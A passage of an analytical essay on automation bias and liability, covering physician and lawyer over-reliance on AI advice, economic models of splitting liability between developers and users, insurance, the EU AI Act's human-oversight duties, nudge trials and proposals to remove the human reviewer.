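The dynamic group ended up 22 points more accurate than the equal-responsibility group, although the two groups changed their diagnoses about equally often. Since their first diagnoses were about equally accurate, the physicians who received reminders were probably better at choosing which diagnoses to change. But the paper does not report how often GPT-5.2 was wrong, so we can't calculate an over-reliance rate or tell how many of GPT-5.2's errors each group caught. The reminder also came at a particular moment and told physicians to look again, which a general threat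 of liability doesn't do.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment at an Indian business school, may provide a fuller answer. It varies both people's trust in an AI forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors. The trial runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers who cite court decisions invented by AI provide a test, outside the laboratory, of whether the threat of liability makes people check. American lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, even if software helped write it. In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem widely known. Since then, any lawyer who follows legal news has had reason to check citations produced by AI.

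The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 1,200 cases in early April 2026, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which covers only the United Kingdom but also includes suspected cases, listed 100 by 28 October.

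Many of these people were not lawyers. Vaquill attributes 885 of the American entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. This rise may not mean that deterrence has failed, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too.

At the rate so far, 2026 would end with about 466 entries involving American lawyers, or 2.25 times the 2025 figure. The share of AI-assisted filings that led to an entry would have fallen by a quarter if lawyers filed three times as many as in 2025, but risen by half if they filed only 1.5 times as many. Nobody knows how many they filed, and Charlotin notes that the database does not track every use of AI in court or every fake citation. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert, so they may catch fake citations they would have missed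 in 2024. Courts often rule months after a filing, so some of the lawyers in the 2026 figures made their mistakes before the latest penalties.

A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of each month's court filings. Researchers could then compare courts that had raised their penalties with courts that had not. If fake citations fell only in the courts that had raised them, that would be good evidence that the threat worked.

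Individual cases show that some lawyers fail to check even when the duty is clear and checking is easy. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. He told the court he had believed the AI's output was accurate, and a threat of punishment can do little to make people check for errors when they believe there are none.

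The financial penalties may also be too small to make lawyers check. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, although an Oregon case led to sanctions and costs of about $110,000. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, 40 minutes of checking citations costs $200. If skipping the check carried a 1% chance of a $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty would be only $30. A lawyer's reputation and licence are worth much more, and courts have begun to threaten them. In June 2026 a federal appeal court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

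Several judges have said that lawyers who promptly admit an error may receive a lighter sanction. This encourages lawyers to correct the record, but it slightly weakens their reason to check before filing.

### When following the machine looks safer

Liability can also make professionals less independent. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability matters* that a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits may do best to follow the AI even when they doubt it. This can be called defensive deference. It is a kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests or treatments to protect themselves and not because the patient needs them.

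Wei and colleagues begin with an "Oracle", an AI system that gives a diagnosis without an explanation. They assume the following outcomes.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees | Nobody is liable | The developer is liable, perhaps with the doctor |
| Doctor disagrees | The doctor alone is liable | Nobody is liable |

Doctors fare better in the table when they agree with the AI system because, if it is wrong, they can argue that making the same mistake as a certified system was not careless, and they can also blame the developer. A doctor who rejected correct advice has neither argument. The mock jurors who were harshest on doctors for rejecting correct advice seem to have reasoned in a similar way.

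The model then compares the expected cost of each choice. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *L* the damages and *s* the share of them that the doctor pays after agreeing with a wrong AI. Agreeing costs the doctor (1 − *p*)*sL* on average, and disagreeing costs *pL*. Agreement is therefore cheaper whenever

*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

If the doctor would pay everything (*s* = 1), agreeing with the AI is cheaper when it is more likely right than wrong, which is also when the patient would want the doctor to agree. If the doctor would pay only a quarter (*s* = 0.25), agreeing is cheaper whenever the AI has more than a 20% chance of being right.

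Liability can give a doctor a financial reason to accept an AI diagnosis that is probably wrong. Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI's diagnosis is wrong. The damages for a mistake would be £100,000. The doctor would pay a quarter of them after agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, but all of them after rejecting a correct one. Agreeing has an expected cost of £17,500 (0.7 × £25,000), and disagreeing has an expected cost of £30,000 (0.3 × £100,000).

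This assumes that a doctor who rejects correct advice always pays. In negligence, a doctor who recorded a good reason has a defence. If such doctors paid only half the time, the expected cost of disagreeing in the example would fall to £15,000, and the doctor would do better to follow their own judgment. A study cited by Wei and colleagues found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU states from 2000 to 2016, little more than one per state per year. If patients rarely sue developers, doctors who follow a wrong AI may still pay most of the damages, so they have less to gain by deferring. The EU's new product liability rules could change this by making claims against developers easier.

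Wei and colleagues propose explanations as a remedy. Their "AI Colleague" explains its conclusions as well as a doctor would, so the doctor can judge them and becomes fully liable for accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one. In their model, *E* measures the quality of the explanation and *k* the doctor's diligence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctor catches a wrong output with probability *kpE*, and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). Independent assessment leaves the doctor with less expected liability than automatic agreement if

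*k* > (1 − *pE*) / [(1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*]

The diligence a doctor needs rises as the AI becomes more accurate, unless its explanations are perfect, in which case 0.5 is always enough. With an explanation rated 0.5, where 1 is perfect, the doctor needs a diligence of 0.81 if the AI is right 70% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time. Even an explanation rated 0.9 requires 0.76 at 95% accuracy. Many competent doctors would then have less liability if they agreed with everything the AI said.

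The model probably overstates how well doctors would check the AI. It leaves out the time that independent assessment takes. It also assumes that doctors find errors more easily as the AI gets more accurate, while automation research suggests that people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. The proposal could also encourage developers to add explanations that do little to reveal errors, because even those would transfer liability to the doctor. Wei and colleagues partly address this by holding the developer responsible if an explanation misrepresents how the AI reached its conclusion and a diligent doctor could not have noticed.

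### A model of shared liability

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask how lawmakers should divide liability between a developer and a user who trusts its AI too much. The injured person in their model is a third party who cannot affect the outcome. The other players make their choices in this order:

1. A policymaker decides what share of the damages the user will pay, written *α*. The developer pays the rest.
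2. The developer, which has no competitors, chooses the AI's accuracy, *q*, and its price. Accuracy is the chance that a prediction is right, and more accuracy costs more to produce.
3. The user decides whether to buy the AI's prediction and, after seeing it, how much effort to put into judging the case.

In a medical version of the model, the AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and a doctor who makes an effort may learn whether treatment would help this patient if the disease were present. The doctor treats if the AI predicts the disease, unless the doctor has learned that treatment would not help. This effort doesn't test the prediction, but it prevents some errors of commission, because some of the patients who are spared treatment are not ill. If the AI predicts no disease, the doctor never treats, so the doctor in this model cannot catch an omission like the missed tumour.

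The user's bias is an overestimate of the AI's accuracy. The user believes the accuracy is *q̃*, which is higher than *q*. If *c* is the harm from treating a healthy patient and *v* is the chance that treatment helps a sick one, the benefit to society of a little more effort is

(1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)*c*

but the benefit that the user sees is

*α*(1 − *q̃*)(1 − *v*)*c*

If a user is liable for all the harm but thinks the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time when it is actually wrong 2% of the time, they will value checking its output at only a quarter of the true benefit. If the developer bears half the liability, this falls to an eighth.

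Without automation bias, full user liability gives the best result. A user who pays for all the harm and knows the AI's true error rate puts in the right amount of effort. That user will also pay more for a more accurate AI, because it reduces the expected damages. The developer can charge for that saving, so it profits from any improvement that prevents more harm than it costs. The developer therefore has the right incentive without being liable, and sharing liability would only make the user less careful.

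Automation bias breaks the link between a system's accuracy and its price, because users pay for the improvement they perceive. If they perceive an improvement from 90% to 95% as one from 92% to 99%, the developer can charge for seven points while delivering five, and will spend too much on accuracy. If they perceive an improvement from 98% to 99% as one from 99.5% to 99.75%, the developer can charge for only a quarter of the benefit and will spend too little. Making the developer pay for part of the actual harm can bring its investment closer to the right level.

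Sharing liability with the developer can also make users try harder, even though they pay a smaller share of the damages. This can happen if users overestimate improvements in the AI's accuracy. When liability is shared, the developer cuts its excessive spending on accuracy, and users put in more effort because they can see that the AI is less reliable. Their effort rises overall if this response is stronger than the effect of their lower liability.

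Sharing liability between developers and users can fail if users underrate improvements in the AI. A developer with more liability has a reason to reduce errors, but users become less careful as the AI improves, and the developer pays for part of the resulting harm. The developer may therefore make the AI more accurate or less accurate. If accuracy rises, users make less effort because they pay less and see less need for it, so society gains only if the extra accuracy prevents enough harm to make up for the lost effort. If accuracy falls, sharing has made the original problem worse and can help only by making users try harder.

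Highly accurate tools are likely to fall into this uncertain category. An AI that is 98% accurate can still improve by two percentage points, but a user who thinks it is already 99.5% accurate can perceive at most half a point of improvement. On average, this user must underrate the remaining improvements.

Obidzinski and Oytana also consider holding the developer liable only if its AI falls below a minimum accuracy. Courts would struggle to set the right minimum and to measure what the developer had invested. A minimum also cannot help where users overestimate improvements, because the developer already spends too much on them. Obidzinski and Oytana accept that shared liability is also hard to design, since the best split depends on how users perceive each tool. A developer without competitors has little reason to correct users who think too highly of its product, though one with competitors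 might correct users' beliefs about rival products.

The model may also describe the wrong bias. The students in Skitka's NASA report thought their aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong ones. Their problem was apparently what they paid attention to, not an inflated belief about accuracy. For people like them, correcting their estimate of the error rate would achieve little, and the accountability experiments are a better guide than this model.

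### A worked example

An example shows how liability rules can lead to different results. Its figures are invented and do not come from Obidzinski and Oytana. An AI system errs in 2% of cases, and each error causes £10,000 of harm unless the user catches it. The user believes the error rate is 0.5%. Checking costs the user £50 a case and catches 60% of errors. The developer can halve the error rate at a cost of £80 a case.

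| Precautions | Expected harm per case | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| Better AI only | £100 | £80 | £180 |
| Checking only | £80 | £50 | £130 |
| Both | £40 | £130 | £170 |

The best result is for the user to check and the developer to leave the AI as it is. Checking prevents £120 of harm a case (60% of £200), but a fully liable user believes the expected harm is only £50, sees a gain of £30 from checking and does not check. The developer does not improve the AI either. If the user thinks an improvement would reduce the error rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, they value it at £25, less than the £80 it costs. Full user liability therefore produces the worst total, £200.

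A fully liable developer would improve the AI, because spending £80 saves it £100 in damages. The user now pays nothing and still doesn't check, so developer liability doesn't reduce checking here. The total falls from £200 to £180, which is still well above the best result.

Splitting liability equally would do worse than making the developer fully liable. By improving the AI, the developer would save £50 in damages and could raise its price by £12.50, but together these would not cover the £80 cost. The user would gain only £15 by checking. Neither would act, and the total would return to £200. In this example, the developer would improve the AI only if it bore at least about 73% of the liability.

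Courts could instead raise the damages that the user pays. If damages were about £16,700, two-thirds more than the harm, a user who believes the error rate is 0.5% would expect to gain just over £50 from checking, and so would check. That gives the best total, £130. But the right increase depends on what the user believes, which a court can't observe. For a user who believed the error rate was 0.1%, the damages would have to exceed £83,000, more than eight times the harm. If the user were convinced that the true rate is 2%, ordinary damages would be enough, since the user would then expect the full £120 gain.

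Professionals are usually liable only if they were careless. If a user who checks can't be liable for the errors that checking misses, checking removes all £50 of perceived liability instead of £30. That equals the cost of checking, so a user who thought the AI even slightly less accurate would check. This works only if a court can tell whether the user really checked. Obidzinski and Oytana assume it can't, because mental effort is hard to observe.

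### What insurance changes

The model also assumes that the user and the developer can pay any damages, and it leaves out insurance. In practice, most doctors and lawyers have insurance or an employer who pays. This protects injured people, since a user with only £5,000 could not fully compensate somebody for £10,000 of harm. But it weakens the threat of liability that is supposed to make the user check the machine.

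In the example, suppose an insurer pays all the user's damages and charges every user the same premium. The user then gains nothing from checking, and raising damages by two-thirds would increase everyone's premium without changing anyone's behaviour. Likewise, a liable developer whose premium stays the same after it improves the AI has no financial reason to spend the £80, and the total goes back to £200.

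An insurer that prices the risk accurately could produce much better results than leaving the user uninsured. It sees many claims, so it may know that the AI errs in 2% of cases even if the user doesn't. Before adding its own costs, it would charge £200 a case for a user who does not check and £80 for one who does. The user would spend £50 on checking to save £120 in premiums, which gives the lowest total cost, £130. The user does not need to know the AI's error rate, because the difference in premiums reflects it.

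Even if the insurer could not observe checking, it could charge less for a safer tool. Halving the error rate would reduce the premium from £200 to £100. Users would then pay up to £100 more for the improved AI, so the developer would spend the £80 needed to improve it. The total would be £180, the same as under developer liability. But a user who believes the expected damages are £50 will think a £200 premium is too high, and may refuse cover unless the law or an employer requires it.

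Insurers may not be able to do this soon. American malpractice premiums depend mainly on a doctor's specialty and location, with limited adjustment for individual behaviour. With so few AI claims to study, insurers have little evidence about which tools fail most often. They could use results from trials instead, or require customers to show how a tool performs on their own past cases.

Insurance can reduce defensive deference or encourage it. A fully insured doctor pays the same whether they follow the AI or reject its advice, so the £12,500 difference in the earlier example falls on the insurer instead. An insurer that finds decisions to reject the advice more expensive to defend in court could tell doctors to follow the software, or charge more to those who often don't. Either would give doctors a new reason to defer.

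Other penalties can still affect people whose insurance covers damages. Lawyers' malpractice policies usually exclude court sanctions, and no policy can restore a suspended lawyer's right to appear in court or repair a damaged reputation. The students in the 2000 experiment risked no money and faced only the prospect of explaining their performance to somebody else. A hospital could create the same expectation by regularly asking radiologists to explain why they accepted certain AI results, including some that turned out to be wrong, without waiting for a patient to sue.

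## Whether oversight rules and better design can correct automation bias

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed. The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent harm by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, and it names automation bias as something that can make that oversight fail. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on automation bias in an opinion, but the final Act gives only a short definition.

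### What the AI Act asks of each party

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the developer must enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

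Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the developer's instructions, as set out in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the text that includes the July 2026 amendments. For a chest X-ray tool, the developer might explain which tumours the tool tends to miss and warn radiologists not to rely on a clear result. The hospital would have to choose radiologists who can judge a film themselves and support them in doing so.

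An injured patient would mainly use a breach of Article 14 as evidence in a product liability claim, where it could lead a court to presume the tool was defective.

### Why awareness may achieve little

A radiologist who knows about automation bias can still miss a tumour because of it, since a warning in a manual does not restore attention at the end of a long list of scans. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will treat Article 14 of the EU AI Act as only a duty to tell people that the bias exists. They argue that the article should demand more, because it requires oversight to be effective.

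They also argue that the Act divides its duties badly. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and what staff have to account for, which the hospital mostly controls. Yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. If a hospital lengthens its radiologists' lists until they have no time to question the software, the developer may still have met all its duties under Article 14.

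Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by reading the two articles together, so that the "competence" and "support" a hospital must provide include help against automation bias. They call this reading plausible, but a court might not adopt it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a German mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, so ordinary competence would not be enough.

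Oversight rules can also bind the hospital through its duty to follow the developer's instructions. If those instructions required radiologists to read each film before opening the tool's result, the hospital would have to organise its work that way. But a developer that sells its tool as a way to save time has little reason to write that instruction.

The Act could also make people distrust AI too much, because it names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. A developer worried about a fine could fill the screen with warnings that lead radiologists to reject good advice, which would harm the hospital and its patients. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred occasional human error to letting machines decide. That preference is easier to defend in a criminal court than in radiology, where most patients probably care more about a correct diagnosis than about who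 makes it.

Some systems are exempt from Article 14. A developer can decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, the system only comments on a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Suppose a program tells a teacher that some of her exam marks are out of line with her usual marking. If she changes them without rereading the papers, the program has in effect set the marks. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the developer itself decides whether the exemption applies before it sells the system, and no regulator checks that decision first.

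### Proving automation bias in court

A patient who blames automation bias for a missed tumour has to show that the radiologist would not have missed it anyway. Researchers normally establish bias by studying many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think recreating a hospital's working conditions in an experiment for one lawsuit would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely instead on psychologists who review the records.

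Suppose the missed-tumour case arose in an EU hospital after the high-risk duties had taken effect. Three kinds of evidence would be especially useful.

| Evidence | What it would help to show | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist's opinion before seeing the AI's result | Whether the all-clear changed the radiologist's mind | Time-stamped drafts in the reporting software |
| How often the radiologist overrode wrong all-clears | Whether the radiologist usually caught the tool's misses | The AI system's log, matched with final reports and later diagnoses |
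| Time spent on the film | Whether the radiologist had time to read it independently | The image viewer's log |

The opinion a radiologist recorded before seeing the tool's result would be the best evidence of whether the tool caused a mistake. If the draft described a suspicious shadow and the radiologist deleted that description a few seconds after opening the result, a court could infer that the tool's all-clear likely prompted the change. If the draft already called the film normal, the tool probably did not cause the mistake, although it may have discouraged a second look.

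Override rates are easy to misread. Suppose the tool clears 2,000 films, of which ten contain tumours, and a careful radiologist finds eight of the ten. That radiologist has agreed with the tool on 99.6% of the films, while a colleague who missed all ten tumours has agreed on 100%. The hospital can tell the two radiologists apart only by checking which patients later proved to have cancer. Reading times are also ambiguous, because an expert may need only a few seconds for an easy film.

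The logs required by the AI Act would provide only part of this evidence. The European Commission's summary of deployers' duties, *Article 26*, says that they must keep an AI system's logs for at least six months. In the missed-tumour case, the cancer was found six months after the X-ray, so a hospital that kept its logs for the minimum period could have deleted them before anyone thought of suing. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, which is a good reason for hospitals to keep logs much longer. But the duty covers logs that the AI system generates, and the drafts and viewing times would probably be in other software, so a hospital could comply with the Act and still be unable to produce them.

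IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversees a system. It recommends recording who reviews the output, what authority they have, when they must intervene and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Later scans established that the patient had cancer, but in other fields nobody may know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which an AI system selects job applicants for interview, and its developer treats the result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so the result fails the developer's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not generally depend on a fixed percentage. If experts cannot agree whether the selection was wrong, a court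 will struggle to decide whether the overseer was wrong to accept it.

### Training and explanations

Training is the remedy that fits Article 26 most directly, but the evidence for it is discouraging. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training and still did worse when the chatbot gave wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

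Letting people experience an automated aid's failures during training may work better than teaching them about bias. In a 2008 experiment, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some participants experience such failures. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that it could fail, although the training did not remove the risk completely. A hospital could do something similar by showing new radiologists 50 old films on which its tool had missed a tumour.

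In Sarah Jabbour's study of acute breathing problems, visual explanations did not prevent a biased model from making clinicians less accurate, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Explanations might help by giving the professional something to check, but doctors who see which part of an image influenced the model may not realize that it drew the wrong conclusion from that part.

The format of a written explanation can also affect how well doctors use AI advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from a language model on radiologists and other physicians. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. Doctors often use such lists themselves, so the format may have made the advice look more careful than it was. Step-by-step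 reasoning makes specific claims that a doctor can check against the image.

These results weaken the proposal by Wei and colleagues to make doctors fully liable once an AI system explains its conclusions well, because an explanation in a familiar format can make an error harder to catch.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can also require doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's, as Mayrhofer recommends. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Deference was particularly strong when they saw the model's explanation first. An explanation may therefore be more useful as a check on an opinion the doctor has already formed.

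But people who decide before seeing an AI's advice still often over-rely on it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers without help and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right alone and the model was wrong, they failed to resist its advice about 35% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 22% to 49%). They also failed to adopt correct advice in about 36% of the cases in which they had been wrong. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it cannot show how much deciding first reduced over-reliance.

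A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to the summary in *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. Changing the order may therefore improve overall accuracy less than its supporters hope.

Requiring radiologists to read films before opening the AI result could still be worthwhile for the records it creates. Because this takes time, a hospital might require it for only a random tenth of films. The hospital could then calculate the over-reliance rate on those films, and a court could see what the radiologist originally thought. Patients whose films weren't selected would get no direct protection, although the hospital could use the results to improve how radiologists read their films too.

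### A trial of warning signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a remedy for automation bias among chatbot users. It is a preprint, posted in June by the Lahore group that ran the earlier trial with planted errors. The group randomly assigned 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with or without a "nudge", a change in how the software presents information that leaves people free to choose. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

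The nudge had two parts. One told doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to stop them from expecting too much. The other gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, under the same title, explains how the light worked. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and the software averaged their answers:

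- **Red** meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange** meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green** meant that all three models were 100% confident. A standard safety warning still appeared.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90%. Confidence ratings of 95%, 85% and 75% average 85%, which is below 90%, so the doctor would see a red light. Doctors in the control group saw the same recommendations without either part of the nudge.

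Reviewers graded the doctors' reasoning, including their final diagnosis and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). Given that interval, the true benefit could be small or quite large. In the same researchers' earlier trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, but that trial used different doctors and an older model.

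The abstract does not report whether the nudge also made doctors less willing to accept correct advice. It gives only the overall difference, although the registration included a plan to compare the nudge's effect under different colours, which could help answer the question. If the score averages all six cases and the nudge had no effect when the advice was correct, it must have raised scores by about 15 points in the three cases with errors. That increase would have to be about 19 points if the nudge lowered scores by 4 points when the advice was correct.

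This matters because real tools are usually wrong much less than half the time. Suppose the second pair of figures were right and a hospital used a chatbot that was wrong in 5% of cases. With the nudge, doctors would gain about 1 point on average from the cases where the chatbot was wrong and lose almost 4 from the others, so they would do worse overall. The nudge would help only if the chatbot were wrong in more than about 17% of cases. If the nudge did not affect doctors' performance when the advice was correct, it would help at any error rate.

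The trial cannot show which part of the nudge worked. The light also depends on other models detecting the error. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and a green light on wrong advice could make doctors trust it more. The models may also detect a planted error more easily than one that a model makes by itself, although the abstract does not report how often the lights were right.

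The chest X-ray tool could give a similar signal. Suppose it highlights an abnormality when its score reaches 50. Films that score 48 and 3 both come back clear, but the radiologist has much more reason to look again at the first. The developer could mark such borderline results at little cost. The signal would also affect liability. A radiologist who ignored a warning would be harder to defend, and a developer that left out a cheap and proven signal might be negligent, although one small preprint probably does not make this signal proven.

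### Planted test errors

A method used in airport security could test whether people still check an AI tool's output. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices them, and then reveals that they were a test. A hospital could similarly add old films showing known tumours to radiologists' lists, with a false all-clear from the AI tool, and reveal the test before anyone filed a report.

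Suppose a department reads 10,000 films a year and adds 100 test films. If radiologists find 60 of the 100 tumours, the department can estimate that they catch between about 50% and 70% of such errors. At two minutes a film, the test would take less than three and a half hours of their time a year, which is little time for a direct measurement of something that is only assumed in many liability rules.

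Test errors might also make people more alert, but perhaps not at this rate. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the X-ray tool wrongly clears one film in 200, the 100 test films would raise wrong all-clears from about one in 200 to three in 200, so the radiologists would still rarely see one. Planting enough errors to change this would use up much of the time the tool saves.

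Hospitals may also avoid such tests because the results could help patients who sue. If a hospital learns that its radiologists catch only 30% of the tool's misses and changes nothing, a patient has strong evidence that the hospital organised the work carelessly. Regulators could require the tests so that hospitals can't avoid creating this evidence by never testing.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

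Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that the law should require human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the checking that these policies require. He concluded that oversight rules can make matters worse, because a government agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by promising human supervision, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the human supervisor when the algorithm fails.

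Suppose an agency approves a system that is wrong in 5% of cases because it expects staff to catch 90% of the errors, leaving 0.5% of cases wrong. If staff actually catch 30%, 3.5% of cases will be wrong, seven times as many as expected. The agency might have rejected the system if it had known this. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

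Green would replace this with "institutional oversight". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the public would have a democratic say in whether to approve it. The institution would also need evidence that any human oversight it relied on works.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's argument applies to badly designed oversight, which organisations can improve. Laux and Ruschemeier take roughly this position. They want the technical standards that support the AI Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on automation bias and algorithm aversion. Developers and deploying organisations would both be held to that research, so their duty would become more demanding as researchers found better remedies. Ideally, Laux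 and Ruschemeier would have every oversight arrangement tested, but they expect little support for requiring this everywhere because of the cost.

The experiments give this reply some support. The nudge improved doctors' scores, and people seem to defer less if they decide first. But the physicians who answered alone first still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong, so better design has not yet made people a dependable safeguard. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore seems right for high-risk uses, where a test like the one with 100 films would be a small burden compared with the possible harm. A bad test result would not by itself justify removing the human, because a reviewer who catches 30% of errors still prevents some harm, as long as the organisation does not claim a rate of 90% and the reviewer does not reject too much good advice.

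### When the human only signs

Under EU data protection law, a decision can already count as automated even if a person formally makes it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions for decisions required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

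In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores predicting whether people would repay loans. Banks used these scores to decide on applications. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank's final decision depended heavily on it, even though the bank had the power to decide otherwise.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, and have staff who are fully aware of automation bias, yet still make an automated decision under the GDPR. This could help a rejected borrower, because the GDPR allows compensation for financial loss, which the new product liability directive does not cover. But it is unclear how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being automated. Laux and Ruschemeier also think it is almost impossible for an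 outsider to prove that a human really made the decision.

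## Who should answer when the AI acts without a human decision

If a human reviewer does little more than sign off on the AI's decisions, an organisation could remove the reviewer. Some writers now expect this to improve parts of medicine, because they think AI will make fewer mistakes working alone. But an injured patient would then have no doctor to sue for the decision.

### The case for removing the human

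*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026), by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, considers whether AI alone will provide better care than physicians who use it. Emanuel and his co-authors expect that it will for five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone reliably outperforms doctors alone at a task, a doctor who corrects its output will probably make care worse. They are responding to the doctor Robert Wachter, who calls care from AI alone medicine's "economy class" and expects the best care to come from physicians who use AI.

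Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The evidence on removing the human comes mainly from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people outperformed the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

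John Whyte of the AMA replied, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anybody with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. He may be right about what patients want, but that does not answer the claim about accuracy. A stronger objection, which Emanuel and his co-authors concede, is that most of their evidence comes from simulations. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes from such studies that AI reasons well about written cases, but does not conclude that it is safe or effective with real patients. One exception is a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. But blood sugar readings quickly reveal a wrong dose, and few medical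 decisions give such prompt feedback.

Besides the Khoslas' business interests mentioned earlier, Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, whose model supplied some of the evidence.

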